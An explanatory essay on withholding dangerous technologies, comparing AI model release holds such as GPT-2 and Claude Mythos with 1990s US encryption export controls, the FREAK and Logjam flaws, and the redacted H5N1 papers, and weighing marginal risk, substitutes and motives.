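# Withholding dangerous technologies from release: caution and commercial signalling

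## What counts as withholding a dangerous technology, and how can its reasons be judged?

Withholding a dangerous technology means keeping it, or part of it, from people who could otherwise use it, because some of them might do harm with it. Companies, scientists and governments have all done so, and outsiders have often doubted their reasons. In February 2019 the AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). In April 2026 Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic gave the model only to partner organisations, on terms that limited them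 to cybersecurity work.

Critics dismissed the decisions to withhold both GPT-2 and Claude Mythos as advertising. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers described the GPT-2 decision as a publicity stunt. The security researcher Bruce Schneier made much the same criticism in 2026 in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*. But the evidence behind the two decisions differed considerably. OpenAI was forecasting fake news and spam, while Anthropic could point to thousands of serious software flaws that its model had already found, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts. Since critics made the same accusation in both cases, it is a poor guide to whether a danger exists.

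A *hold* is a decision not to release a technology, or to release it late, in part, or only to chosen users. Most holds concern *dual-use* technologies, which can be used for both good and harm. For example, a technology that finds software flaws can help maintainers fix them, but it can also help thieves exploit them. Withholding it from thieves usually means withholding it from some maintainers too.

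### The forms of hold

| Form | How it works | Who can use the technology meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Non-publication | The developer keeps the technology private | The developer alone |
| Redaction | Authors publish a result without the details needed to repeat it | Anyone able to fill the gap |
| Export control | A state demands a licence before the technology leaves the country | Users at home and licensed buyers abroad |
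| Staged release | The developer publishes weaker or smaller versions first and the full one later | Everyone, in the weaker version |
| Restricted access | Only vetted users work with the technology, usually on the developer's own systems | The vetted users |
| Coordinated disclosure | The finder of a software flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after an agreed time | The finder and the maker |

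AI developers have an especially wide choice of how to release a model, because it can run on the developer's own computers while customers send it requests. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sets out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through the cloud or a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Each move towards openness gives up some control. The biggest move is to *open weights*, a model's trained parameters, published so that anyone can download and run them. A developer that hosts a model can watch how people use it and cut off a customer. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that once the weights are published, nobody can recall the copies, and users can train the safety measures away. A developer can therefore reverse a decision to withhold weights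 at any time, but not a decision to publish them.

In practice developers mix the forms. By May 2019 OpenAI was publishing a mid-sized GPT-2 while sharing larger versions privately with partners.

Some withholding is temporary and meant to leave time for a particular task. In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw bets that the software maker can repair it before somebody else discovers it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) finds a similar deadline in a *defender-first window*, a period before wider release when only defenders have a capability. They must finish putting their protection in place before the public release date, and before attackers get the capability some other way. Staged release instead allows time to study each version before the next one appears. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 US government report on open weights, quotes Solaiman's estimate that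 substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

### Holds by developers and holds by states

Only a state can impose export controls, as the US government did on encryption software in the 1990s. A private developer can choose any of the other forms of withholding, and a state can sometimes order those too. Who made the decision matters when judging the reasons for it.

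A developer's decision to withhold a technology is usually voluntary. Anthropic noted that its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to keep Mythos from general release, so it could change its mind without breaking them. Such a decision also covers only that company's product, and the company may have commercial reasons for it.

A state's decision to withhold a technology is backed by legal penalties and binds every firm in its territory, though it has less force abroad. A government has no product to sell, but it can have other interests, such as being able to read foreign communications. The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024, and NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that common schemes for staged and gated access leave the decision with the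 developer, and proposes that regulators run the tiers of access instead.

### Marginal risk and substitutes

Locksmiths had this argument in the nineteenth century, when many well-meaning people thought that discussing the weaknesses of locks in public taught dishonesty. An 1853 *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, excerpted online by the OSIRIS Lab at New York University, calls this a fallacy because rogues "are very keen in their profession" and knew about lockpicking long before locksmiths discussed it.

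Suppose a locksmith decides not to publish a pamphlet on picking a common lock. This doesn't hinder a practised burglar, who has already learned from other burglars. It does stop a bored teenager who would have tried the method on a neighbour's shed, but it also deprives a householder who would have read the pamphlet and bought a better lock.

The burglar's other teachers are *substitutes*, or other routes to the withheld capability. The pamphlet's *marginal risk* is the harm it would add beyond what people could already do with substitutes. Kapoor and colleagues apply the same idea to open AI models, comparing them with closed models and with older technology such as web search. For instance, a language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but much of that information is already on the internet.

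Commey lists several other ways to get a withheld AI model's capabilities: independent development, theft, leaks, distillation (training a copy on the original's answers), access bought through middlemen, and releases by foreign or competing developers. Withholding delays only the people who lack all of these routes. If well-funded attackers find one sooner than small organisations trying to defend themselves, withholding can delay the defenders more than the attackers.

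A substitute also has to be adequate for the task. Commey notes that one model might replace another for finding flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion on its own. Part of the dispute over Mythos is about whether other models are adequate substitutes. Schneier holds that many smaller models are just as capable. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports a score of 57.2 for Mythos on one test of cyber skill and 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which makes GPT-5.5 look more like a partial substitute than a full one.

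Measuring marginal risk properly is laborious. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps:

1. Name the threat, and who would carry it out with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists already.
3. Establish which defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence of what the release would add.
5. Ask how easily new defences could answer the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

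They checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They then applied the test to two cases themselves. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use them too. This judgement applied to the models of early 2024, and they expected the risk to change as models improved. For sexual images of real people, faked without their consent, they found the marginal risk considerable, because open models had made it much easier for non-experts to produce images of a specific person and there were already victims. Most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

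If every developer judges the marginal risk of its release by comparing it with everyone else's, each can excuse itself by pointing to the others. NTIA adopted marginal risk as its standard but warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

### Three questions that people merge

An argument about a hold is usually three arguments at once:

- Was the danger real?
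- Did the hold reduce it?
- Was the stated reason the real one?

Judging a decision to withhold a technology requires separate evidence about the danger, the effect of withholding and the motive. The danger depends on what the technology lets people do that its substitutes don't, and tests can settle some of that. The effect depends on how soon substitutes arrived and what anyone did in the meantime. Motive is the hardest to establish because outsiders can only infer it from conduct, particularly from *costly signals*, which are actions that an insincere party would lose too much by copying.

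Calling a decision to withhold a model a "publicity stunt" is a claim about motive. Evidence that the model was not very dangerous doesn't prove that claim, because a developer can be honestly wrong about the danger. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it was not sure its decision on GPT-2 was the right one, and called it an experiment. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* later judged the fear of GPT-2 misinformation overblown, but OpenAI could have been sincere even if that judgment is correct.

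A selfish motive also doesn't show that a hold is useless. Suppose a company sells a hacking model to only a few large customers because it lacks the computers to serve more, but gives safety as its reason. Although that reason is false, attackers still have to wait, and the customers can repair their software in the meantime. Real motives are probably more mixed. In Commey's model, a private developer aims to maximize profit minus whatever share of the harm it takes into account, and a single hold can both raise profit and reduce that harm.

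A hold can also be sincere, address a real danger and achieve nothing, if an adequate substitute appears the following week.

Some people judged OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 on other grounds. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers saw the decision as a deliberate effort to create hype. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the decision as a start on norms for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected that it had hinted at dangers without backing them up.

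### Why "nothing bad happened" is weak evidence

Six months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI reported that it had found no attempts at malicious use. Such a finding could mean that the danger was a false alarm, that withholding the technology prevented harm, or that harm came later, once people had learned to use it or had stopped looking for misuse.

The better a hold on release works, the less an observer learns from the absence of harm. In an invented example, an observer starts with even odds that the danger is real. If it is real, the hold leaves a 5 per cent chance of visible harm within six months; if it is a false alarm, the chance is zero. Six months without visible harm then raise the observer's belief in a false alarm from 50 per cent to about 51 per cent. Without the hold, a real danger might have had a 60 per cent chance of causing visible harm in that time, and six months without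 any would have raised the belief to about 71 per cent.

By August 2019, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the complete GPT-2, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. If other groups had the capability and it still did no visible damage, OpenAI's withholding of the model cannot have done much to prevent harm. But some of the five groups also chose a staged release, which weakens the comparison. CSET also describes an independent researcher, Conor Leahy, who said he had replicated the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, then kept it private after talking to OpenAI and others. Withholding GPT-2 may therefore have worked partly by persuading people whom OpenAI could not compel to hold back.

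Waiting for firm evidence of harm also carries a risk. NTIA points out that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model may emerge only after its release, when it is too late to withhold a model with open weights.

### Four facts that make holds comparable

Judging the reasons for withholding a technology starts with the harm people feared, as they described it at the time. The Decoder attributes the phrase "too dangerous to release" to OpenAI, but it does not appear in the 2019 announcement. There, OpenAI listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, spam and phishing, which are serious harms but well short of catastrophe.

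The next consideration is the time until a substitute adequate for the feared misuse appeared, because this limits how long a hold can delay that misuse. For AI models with cyber skills, the time may be short. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that two Chinese models performed like US models released four to seven months earlier.

The harm observed needs a note of who was looking, and for how long.

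The last fact is what society loses when a developer withholds a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not count this loss, which is easy to miss because it falls on people who never had the technology. Vanya Cohen, who recreated GPT-2 soon after finishing a master's degree at Brown University, argued to MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best available tools for detecting the text they produced. In 2026 external researchers got no access to Mythos and had to use public models instead.

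## What did the 1990s limits on exporting encryption achieve?

For most of the 1990s, US companies needed government permission to sell strong encryption abroad. The limits probably delayed the spread of encryption by some years, which was the government's aim. They did not stop anyone determined to get it, and they left many ordinary users with weak protection. Fifteen years after the government relaxed the limits, researchers found that software written to comply with them had made modern websites easier to attack.

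### Keys and how long it takes to guess them

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. On a computer, the key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. An eavesdropper can try every possible key until the message makes sense, which is called brute force. If the encryption has no other weakness, each added bit doubles the work of breaking it. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2¹⁶ times as many, so finding it takes about 65,000 times as long.

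The time needed to break a key also depends on the computer. *Export Controls* (1996), part of a National Research Council report that Congress ordered, reports that a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key in January 1996. The student used one $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. In 1998 the digital-rights group EFF built a machine, for less than $250,000, that tested about 90 billion keys a second.

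| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 830,000 a second | Time at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

On average an attacker finds the right key after trying about half of the possible keys, and the MIT student needed eight days. Faster computers don't help much against 128-bit keys. Even at the higher speed, trying them all would take billions of times the age of the universe.

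The table covers symmetric encryption, in which the same key scrambles and unscrambles a message. Two strangers on the internet must first agree on such a key without an eavesdropper learning it. Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced in 1976, solves that problem. In one common form, a website publishes a large number made by multiplying two primes, and unlocking the messages others send requires knowing those primes, which an attacker can learn by factoring the number. Factoring is much faster than trying every key, so public keys have to be longer than symmetric ones. *Strong Cryptography* (Reinhold, 1999), a paper opposing the export limits, cites a recommendation of at least 1,024 bits for moderate security.

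### Encryption as a munition

Until 1996, US rules classed most encryption products as munitions. To export one, a company needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications. Inside the United States, anyone could sell or use encryption of any strength.

In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on a faster way to move mass-market programs to the Commerce Department's more lenient list of dual-use goods. Programs qualified if they used approved methods with 40-bit keys, and the public keys that protected the exchange of those keys could have no more than 512 bits. The National Research Council could find no analysis behind the figure of 40 and thought it was most likely a political compromise. But banks could use encryption of any strength for money transactions, and US-controlled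 firms abroad could usually get licences for stronger products.

Even 40-bit encryption could cause the intelligence agencies trouble. Diffie and Landau estimate in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that a personal computer of 1992 could break such a key in a month or so. That may be fast enough to read one suspect's letter, but an agency that scans the world's traffic has only a fraction of a second to decide whether to record a message. Weak encryption on even a few per cent of that traffic would have been a serious obstacle, so the NSA had more to fear from encryption that everybody used automatically than from very strong encryption that few people used.

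### From PGP to the relaxation of 2000

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Jarvis and Martin write in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that possible legislation against encryption had sped up PGP's development. Zimmermann claimed to share the code only with US citizens, but somebody posted it on the internet and it quickly spread around the world. In 1993 US Customs opened a formal investigation into whether this was an illegal export. Prosecutors dropped the investigation in 1996 without giving a reason. Reinhold suspected that they could not work out who had exported the program.

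Meanwhile the government tried to offer the public strong encryption that the police could still unlock. In 1992 AT&T had announced a telephone that encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's 56-bit standard for civilian use. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), officials wanted to prevent a mass market in telephones that police could not tap. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip instead. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each store half of it. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, police with a warrant could obtain both halves and listen in.

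Almost all the written comments on Clipper opposed it, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that could let people use the chip's encryption without giving the government access. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history sympathetic to the critics, calls this the final blow to the chip.

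After Clipper, the administration continued to promote escrow through the export rules. From October 1996 it offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to build products from which someone could recover the keys. Each licence lasted six months, and a company that made no progress could lose it. Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people from government, industry and civil-liberties groups about why the policy collapsed. Most gave the greatest weight to industry's argument that foreigners would not buy products whose keys the US government could get, but an NSA technical director credited the courts. Only about a fifth of the people they approached took part, so the majority view is informed but may not be representative.

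The best-known court case began in February 1995, when Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint on it. President Clinton moved civilian encryption off the munitions list and under the Commerce Department's control that November, but Patel found the new rules unconstitutional too. An appeals court agreed in May 1999, then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the Supreme Court never decided the question. In a related case, the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a book of encryption source code but not a disk containing the same code.

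In its report, published in the summer of 1996, the National Research Council's panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended gradually relaxing the export controls, but not abolishing them, and said that products with DES should be easy to export. Many critics of the controls had expected the panel to back the administration, because former officials dominated its sixteen members and thirteen members had received security clearances.

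By 1999 a bill to free most encryption exports had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. In September the White House announced that it would change the rules itself, and the new ones took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a government review, but limits remained on selling specialised equipment to foreign governments. Diffie and Landau regard this as a clever compromise, because national communication systems were the NSA's main target.

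### What the government feared

After speaking to senior officials, the National Research Council described two purposes behind the controls. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption so that the NSA could keep reading foreign communications. The other was to let the government see what companies were building, because licence applicants had to explain their products in detail. Intelligence officials already accepted that they would lose access in the long run and wanted to delay that loss, so the eventual spread of encryption does not show that the policy failed.

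The FBI worried about criminals at home. In a classified 1992 report quoted by Jarvis and Martin, it warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". It wanted legitimate users to have encryption that their adversaries could not break but that police could decrypt in real time, and it wanted to prohibit all other encryption. Many cryptographers thought it was impossible to build such a system without weakening everybody's security.

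This fear was mostly about the future. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and publicly supported Clipper, told Jarvis and Martin that the bureau was not having much trouble with encryption at the time. The FBI could still have been sincere, because a government that wants to keep wiretaps useful has to act before everyone's telephone encrypts calls.

The export limits did not restrict sales to Americans, and Congress had never passed a law that did, but the limits served the FBI's purpose at home indirectly. US computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and many chose to sell one weak version everywhere instead of paying to support two. The FBI told the National Research Council in 1995 that export controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption products within the United States. Diffie and Landau judge that the government came to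 use the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for the foreign one. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* likewise describes the administration using export approvals to steer companies towards key recovery.

### Substitutes abroad

The two sides argued most about whether foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere. In June 1993 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market and 133 American ones. By March 1996 a security company called Trusted Information Systems had identified 1,181 products worldwide, including American ones. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University found that development was spreading to more countries (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*). They collected information on 805 products from 35 countries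 outside the United States, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016).

A count of products can exaggerate the supply of adequate substitutes. Trusted Information Systems had brochures for the more than 800 products in its survey at the time, but working copies of fewer than a tenth. When the National Research Council read some of the brochures and manuals for foreign products, it found poor designs. One British program accepted a key of a single character, and an Israeli product came with a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. American products were not clearly better. A magazine reviewer with no skill in cryptography opened files protected by four of eight popular US programs in less than two hours.

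Convenience mattered more than the number of products. Most foreign encryption came as separate security software, which people had to find, install and remember to use. A Commerce Department and NSA study released in January 1996 found no general-purpose software with built-in encryption from any manufacturer outside the United States. PGP was also hard to use. EFF co-founder Mitch Kapor told Jarvis and Martin that it required a technical expert.

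The NSA seems to have understood this. Stewart Baker, its chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency would gladly have let criminals and hobbyists write their own encryption if it could have kept every company with revenue above $10 million out of the business. The NSA expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit.

Foreign ministries and rich drug cartels could therefore hire experts and use the existing substitutes, and major powers already made their own codes. The substitutes were not good enough for an office worker who would encrypt a document only if the word processor did it automatically. The controls were thus least effective against the most capable adversaries. They worked better against everyone else, including careless criminals and poorer governments, whose messages could also be valuable to intercept.

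Foreign competitors were catching up by the end of the decade. In 1998 a presidential advisory committee reported that US software firms were arranging for foreign partners to add the encryption they could not export themselves. It named German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli companies among the beneficiaries of US policy. The US Department of Commerce still argued in 2001 that its remaining controls could be very effective, because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption and most new suppliers were in friendly countries.

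### How weak the permitted encryption was

Amateurs could break exportable 40-bit encryption years before the government relaxed the limit. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, took up a public challenge to decrypt a test order sent to Netscape's online shop. About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers found the key in eight days, after trying slightly more than half the possibilities. Doligez noted that many people had access to that much computing power. The following January, an MIT student broke the same kind of encryption with a single computer.

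The 56-bit keys the government offered in October 1996 did not stay safe for long either. In July 1998, EFF's machine found a 56-bit DES key in less than three days.

These demonstrations undercut the claim that exportable products gave businesses adequate protection. But the limit could still have been useful to the NSA, which wanted foreigners to use keys it could break.

### The cost to companies and users

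Opponents of the controls produced several estimates of what American firms were losing:

| Estimate | Who produced it | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| $160 million in 1993 | National Computer Security Association, cited by the Software Publishers Association | Known losses |
| $6–9 billion, as of 1993 | Business Software Alliance, a trade group | Company revenue at risk |
| $30–60 billion in 2000 | Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of large computer companies | Sales of computer systems that the controls might affect |
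| $35–96 billion over five years from 1998 | Economic Strategy Institute, a research group in Washington | Direct and indirect losses |

The affected industry produced most of these figures. Thirteen large technology companies, including IBM and AT&T, sponsored the Computer Systems Policy Project's study, according to the San Francisco Examiner's *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (1996), which reported that US companies would lose up to $60 billion. But the National Research Council describes the $30–60 billion as "potential revenue exposure", meaning sales that could be lost. Most customers buy a computer system for reasons other than encryption, and not all of them would have gone elsewhere because strong encryption was missing.

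The Economic Strategy Institute's study had more distance from the industry, according to its main author, Erik Olbeter. He called it the first systematic calculation by an organisation outside the high-tech business, as *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998) reports. The study's total included indirect losses, such as those of companies that avoided cheaper computer networks for fear of eavesdroppers. Lost sales of encryption software made up only about $9 billion, according to Edupage's *U.S. Encryption Policy Could Cost Companies $9 Billion* (1998). *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh, 1998) suggested that the larger total might be just somebody's best guess. Neither Gillogly nor McCullagh reported who had paid for the study.

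The National Research Council estimated that the export controls affected a market worth anywhere from several hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions, and could not narrow the estimate to within a factor of 100. Lost sales are hard to count because a foreign customer may reject an American product over its price or never ask for a bid. One company, however, told the Software Publishers Association that it had lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell DES-based encryption to a foreign firm.

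The limits also weakened security for users, including Americans, who could legally buy any encryption they wanted. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in shops, but its free download had only 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans used the free download. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which domestic customers could replace but often wouldn't. Companies also removed security features that the rules allowed. One vendor, fearing the licensing process, removed all the cryptography from a product, including the part that checked users' identities, which it could have exported freely.

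### What the agencies lost, and how much time they gained

The agencies appear to have lost little in the years just after 2000. An analysis in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls the damage to intelligence collection "minimal". Few people used encryption even after it became easy to get, because it cost extra, was hard to set up and slowed computers down. Meanwhile, the growth of the internet gave the agencies far more to read.

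If this is right, it counts against the government's predictions, but it also weakens its critics' argument that the controls were holding back strong demand. If the controls had been the main obstacle, the use of encryption should have jumped soon after January 2000. Few people took it up, so cost and indifference must also have held it back, and the controls can't have been protecting much by their final years.

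Defenders of the controls can reply that their effect came earlier. The National Research Council, which wanted looser rules, agreed that the controls had done a good deal to slow the use of encryption worldwide. American firms dominated the software market, the controls limited what those firms sold abroad, and foreign firms had not filled the gap. Diffie and Landau, also critics, judge that the US used export controls for fifty years to prevent widespread encryption and succeeded for forty of them. The delay can also outlast the controls, because once a company has built its systems around a program without encryption, replacing that program is expensive.

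Nobody can say with confidence how much of the delay the controls caused, though it may have been several years. Encryption was rare inside the United States too, which suggests that users were indifferent. But Americans were often using software that companies had weakened for export, so the domestic market doesn't show what would have happened without controls. The National Research Council thought that both causes probably contributed.

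Encryption eventually reached people who had never asked for it. In September 2014 Apple announced that new versions of its phone software would encrypt data by default, and Google followed within days. Kehl and colleagues report that the FBI's director complained this would let people "place themselves beyond the law". Baker told Jarvis and Martin that the NSA had been right in the 1990s, and that the world was only beginning to see what criminals and terrorists would do with unbreakable encryption on ordinary devices. On this view, the quiet years after 2000 are weak evidence of how large the danger is.

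The NSA also found other ways to collect information. Documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe an aggressive effort, from about 2000, to get around common internet encryption, partly by planting weaknesses in commercial products. Under a separate programme, the agency collected data from large American internet companies. Jarvis and Martin suggest that it may have put more money into covert methods because it had lost the public argument. The 2000 decision may therefore look harmless partly because of this extra work.

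### FREAK and Logjam: the weak keys return

In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, in the encryption that protects websites. Both came from the export rules of the 1990s.

When a browser connects to a secure website, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the website picks one. In the 1990s, an American website that wanted foreign visitors had to accept browsers that supported only weak, export-grade encryption. Programmers therefore built the weak methods into web software alongside the strong ones. After 2000 many left them in place, since they seemed harmless when two modern programs would normally choose something stronger.

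An attacker positioned between the browser and the website, such as one running a public wireless network, can interfere with this choice. In FREAK, the attacker alters the browser's opening message so that it requests an export-grade public key, and the website replies with a 512-bit key, the old legal maximum. The browser's original message did not request such a key, so the browser should reject it, but programming errors led several popular browsers to accept it. The attacker can then factor the 512-bit number and read or change the traffic. Many websites used the same export key for long periods, so factoring one number could expose many connections.

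In *The 1999 Crypto Year-in-Review*, Schneier (1999) described how a team had factored a 512-bit number over seven months with about 300 workstations and personal computers. He said that anyone using 512-bit keys should have moved to longer ones years before. By 2015, factoring a number of that size took only hours on rented computers.

Logjam attacks another way of agreeing on a key, called Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which both sides calculate with a large prime number. Again the attacker alters the opening message, this time so that the website uses a 512-bit prime. The fault lay in the protocol, the shared rules for setting up a connection, not just in particular browsers. The website signed its reply to prove it was genuine, but the signature did not cover the method it had chosen, so the browser could mistake the weak reply for a normal one. Most of the work of breaking such an exchange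 depends only on the prime, and many websites used the same one, so an attacker could do the slow part once and then quickly break each new connection that used that prime.

People were at risk even when their browser and their bank's website both supported strong encryption. The government could change its export rules in a day, but it could not remove the weak methods from software already in use around the world. Browser makers responded to the two flaws by making their browsers reject such short keys, and website operators began switching off the export modes. It is not known how often attackers had used either flaw before then.

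## What happened when researchers held back dangerous biology and software flaws?

The US government had an interest in limiting encryption because its agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Scientists and security researchers who hold back a finding usually have less to gain. They rarely have a product to sell, and they can lose credit by keeping a discovery private. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers choose not to publish. Having less to gain makes the researchers' stated reasons easier to believe, but it doesn't show that holding back did any good. Holding back helped most when a specific group had something to fix and knew how long they had to fix it.

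### The H5N1 bird flu papers

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. H5N1 rarely infects humans and hardly ever spreads between them, but Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization (WHO) figures of 454 deaths among 860 confirmed cases since 2003. The true death rate may be lower, because people who never see a doctor aren't counted.

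Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts, to review both drafts. The board worried that someone could use the papers to make a virus and start a pandemic. Other critics worried more that a virus would accidentally escape from a laboratory, which editing the papers could not prevent.

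In December 2011 all 23 members of the board recommended that the journals print the main findings but redact the experimental details. The request was non-binding, according to the *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) from the National Institutes of Health, which had funded the work. Both journals agreed, although in 2005 another journal had turned down a similar government request and published a paper on how terrorists might poison the US milk supply. Holtcamp (2012) reports in *One Study, Two Paths* that *Science* agreed on one condition, that the government provide a "written, transparent plan" for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

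The government never got such a system working. At a WHO meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised drafts, and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications. The US government accepted this advice in April.

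The board's official reason was that the papers were less dangerous than it had thought. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly virulent and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. They had also seen new evidence that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority read the same revised draft but thought that Fouchier's viruses seemed as virulent as the natural strain, and that existing surveillance was too slow to make much use of his data.

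Board members gave other explanations. Ken Berns told Holtcamp that redaction had failed because there was no good international way to send the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. Michael Osterholm, a flu expert on the board, complained that the March meeting was "one-sided" and designed to produce its eventual outcome, CTV News reported. The members heard that the data would help surveillance, for example, but nobody briefed them on how well existing surveillance worked.

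These accounts are compatible. Without a system for sharing the details, the board could not choose a middle course and had to either publish them to everyone or hide them from flu researchers too. Both the majority and the minority called the need for such a system critical.

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. Dutch officials saw an export licence as the only tool they had, according to slides hosted by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021). Fouchier had said he would never apply for one, but he did, under protest. He might otherwise have faced up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The government granted the licence in late April 2012, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*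 (2012).

Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to contest the licence requirement. A district court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Fouchier had already applied for the licence and received it. The case left open whether a state may demand a licence before somebody publishes research, as did Daniel Bernstein's earlier lawsuit over encryption.

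*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause harm. That counts against the minority's fear of misuse in the near term, although it says little about an attack that was always unlikely. The delay had a cost too, because health officials had a use for this kind of research. It has informed flu surveillance and pandemic planning in parts of Asia and the Middle East, according to *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*

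### From holding back papers to holding back experiments

Redaction came late in the H5N1 research, after Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. Once a manuscript exists, controlling where copies go is almost impossible. Lewis and colleagues add that arguing publicly over whether to publish something can draw it to the attention of people who might misuse it. The NSABB wanted institutions and funders to identify risky experiments before anyone performed them.

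In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop for 60 days any work that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They kept extending the pause and ended it after a year. In February 2013 the US health department issued rules for funding such experiments. One rule required that any virus the experiment produced could also arise through natural evolution.

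Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, considers this the most important of the rules. If a virus would almost never arise in nature, people are likely to catch it only from the laboratory that made it, and studying it does little to protect them. Epstein criticises the government's 2024 policy for dropping the requirement. Both the 2013 rules and the 2024 policy applied only to government-funded research.

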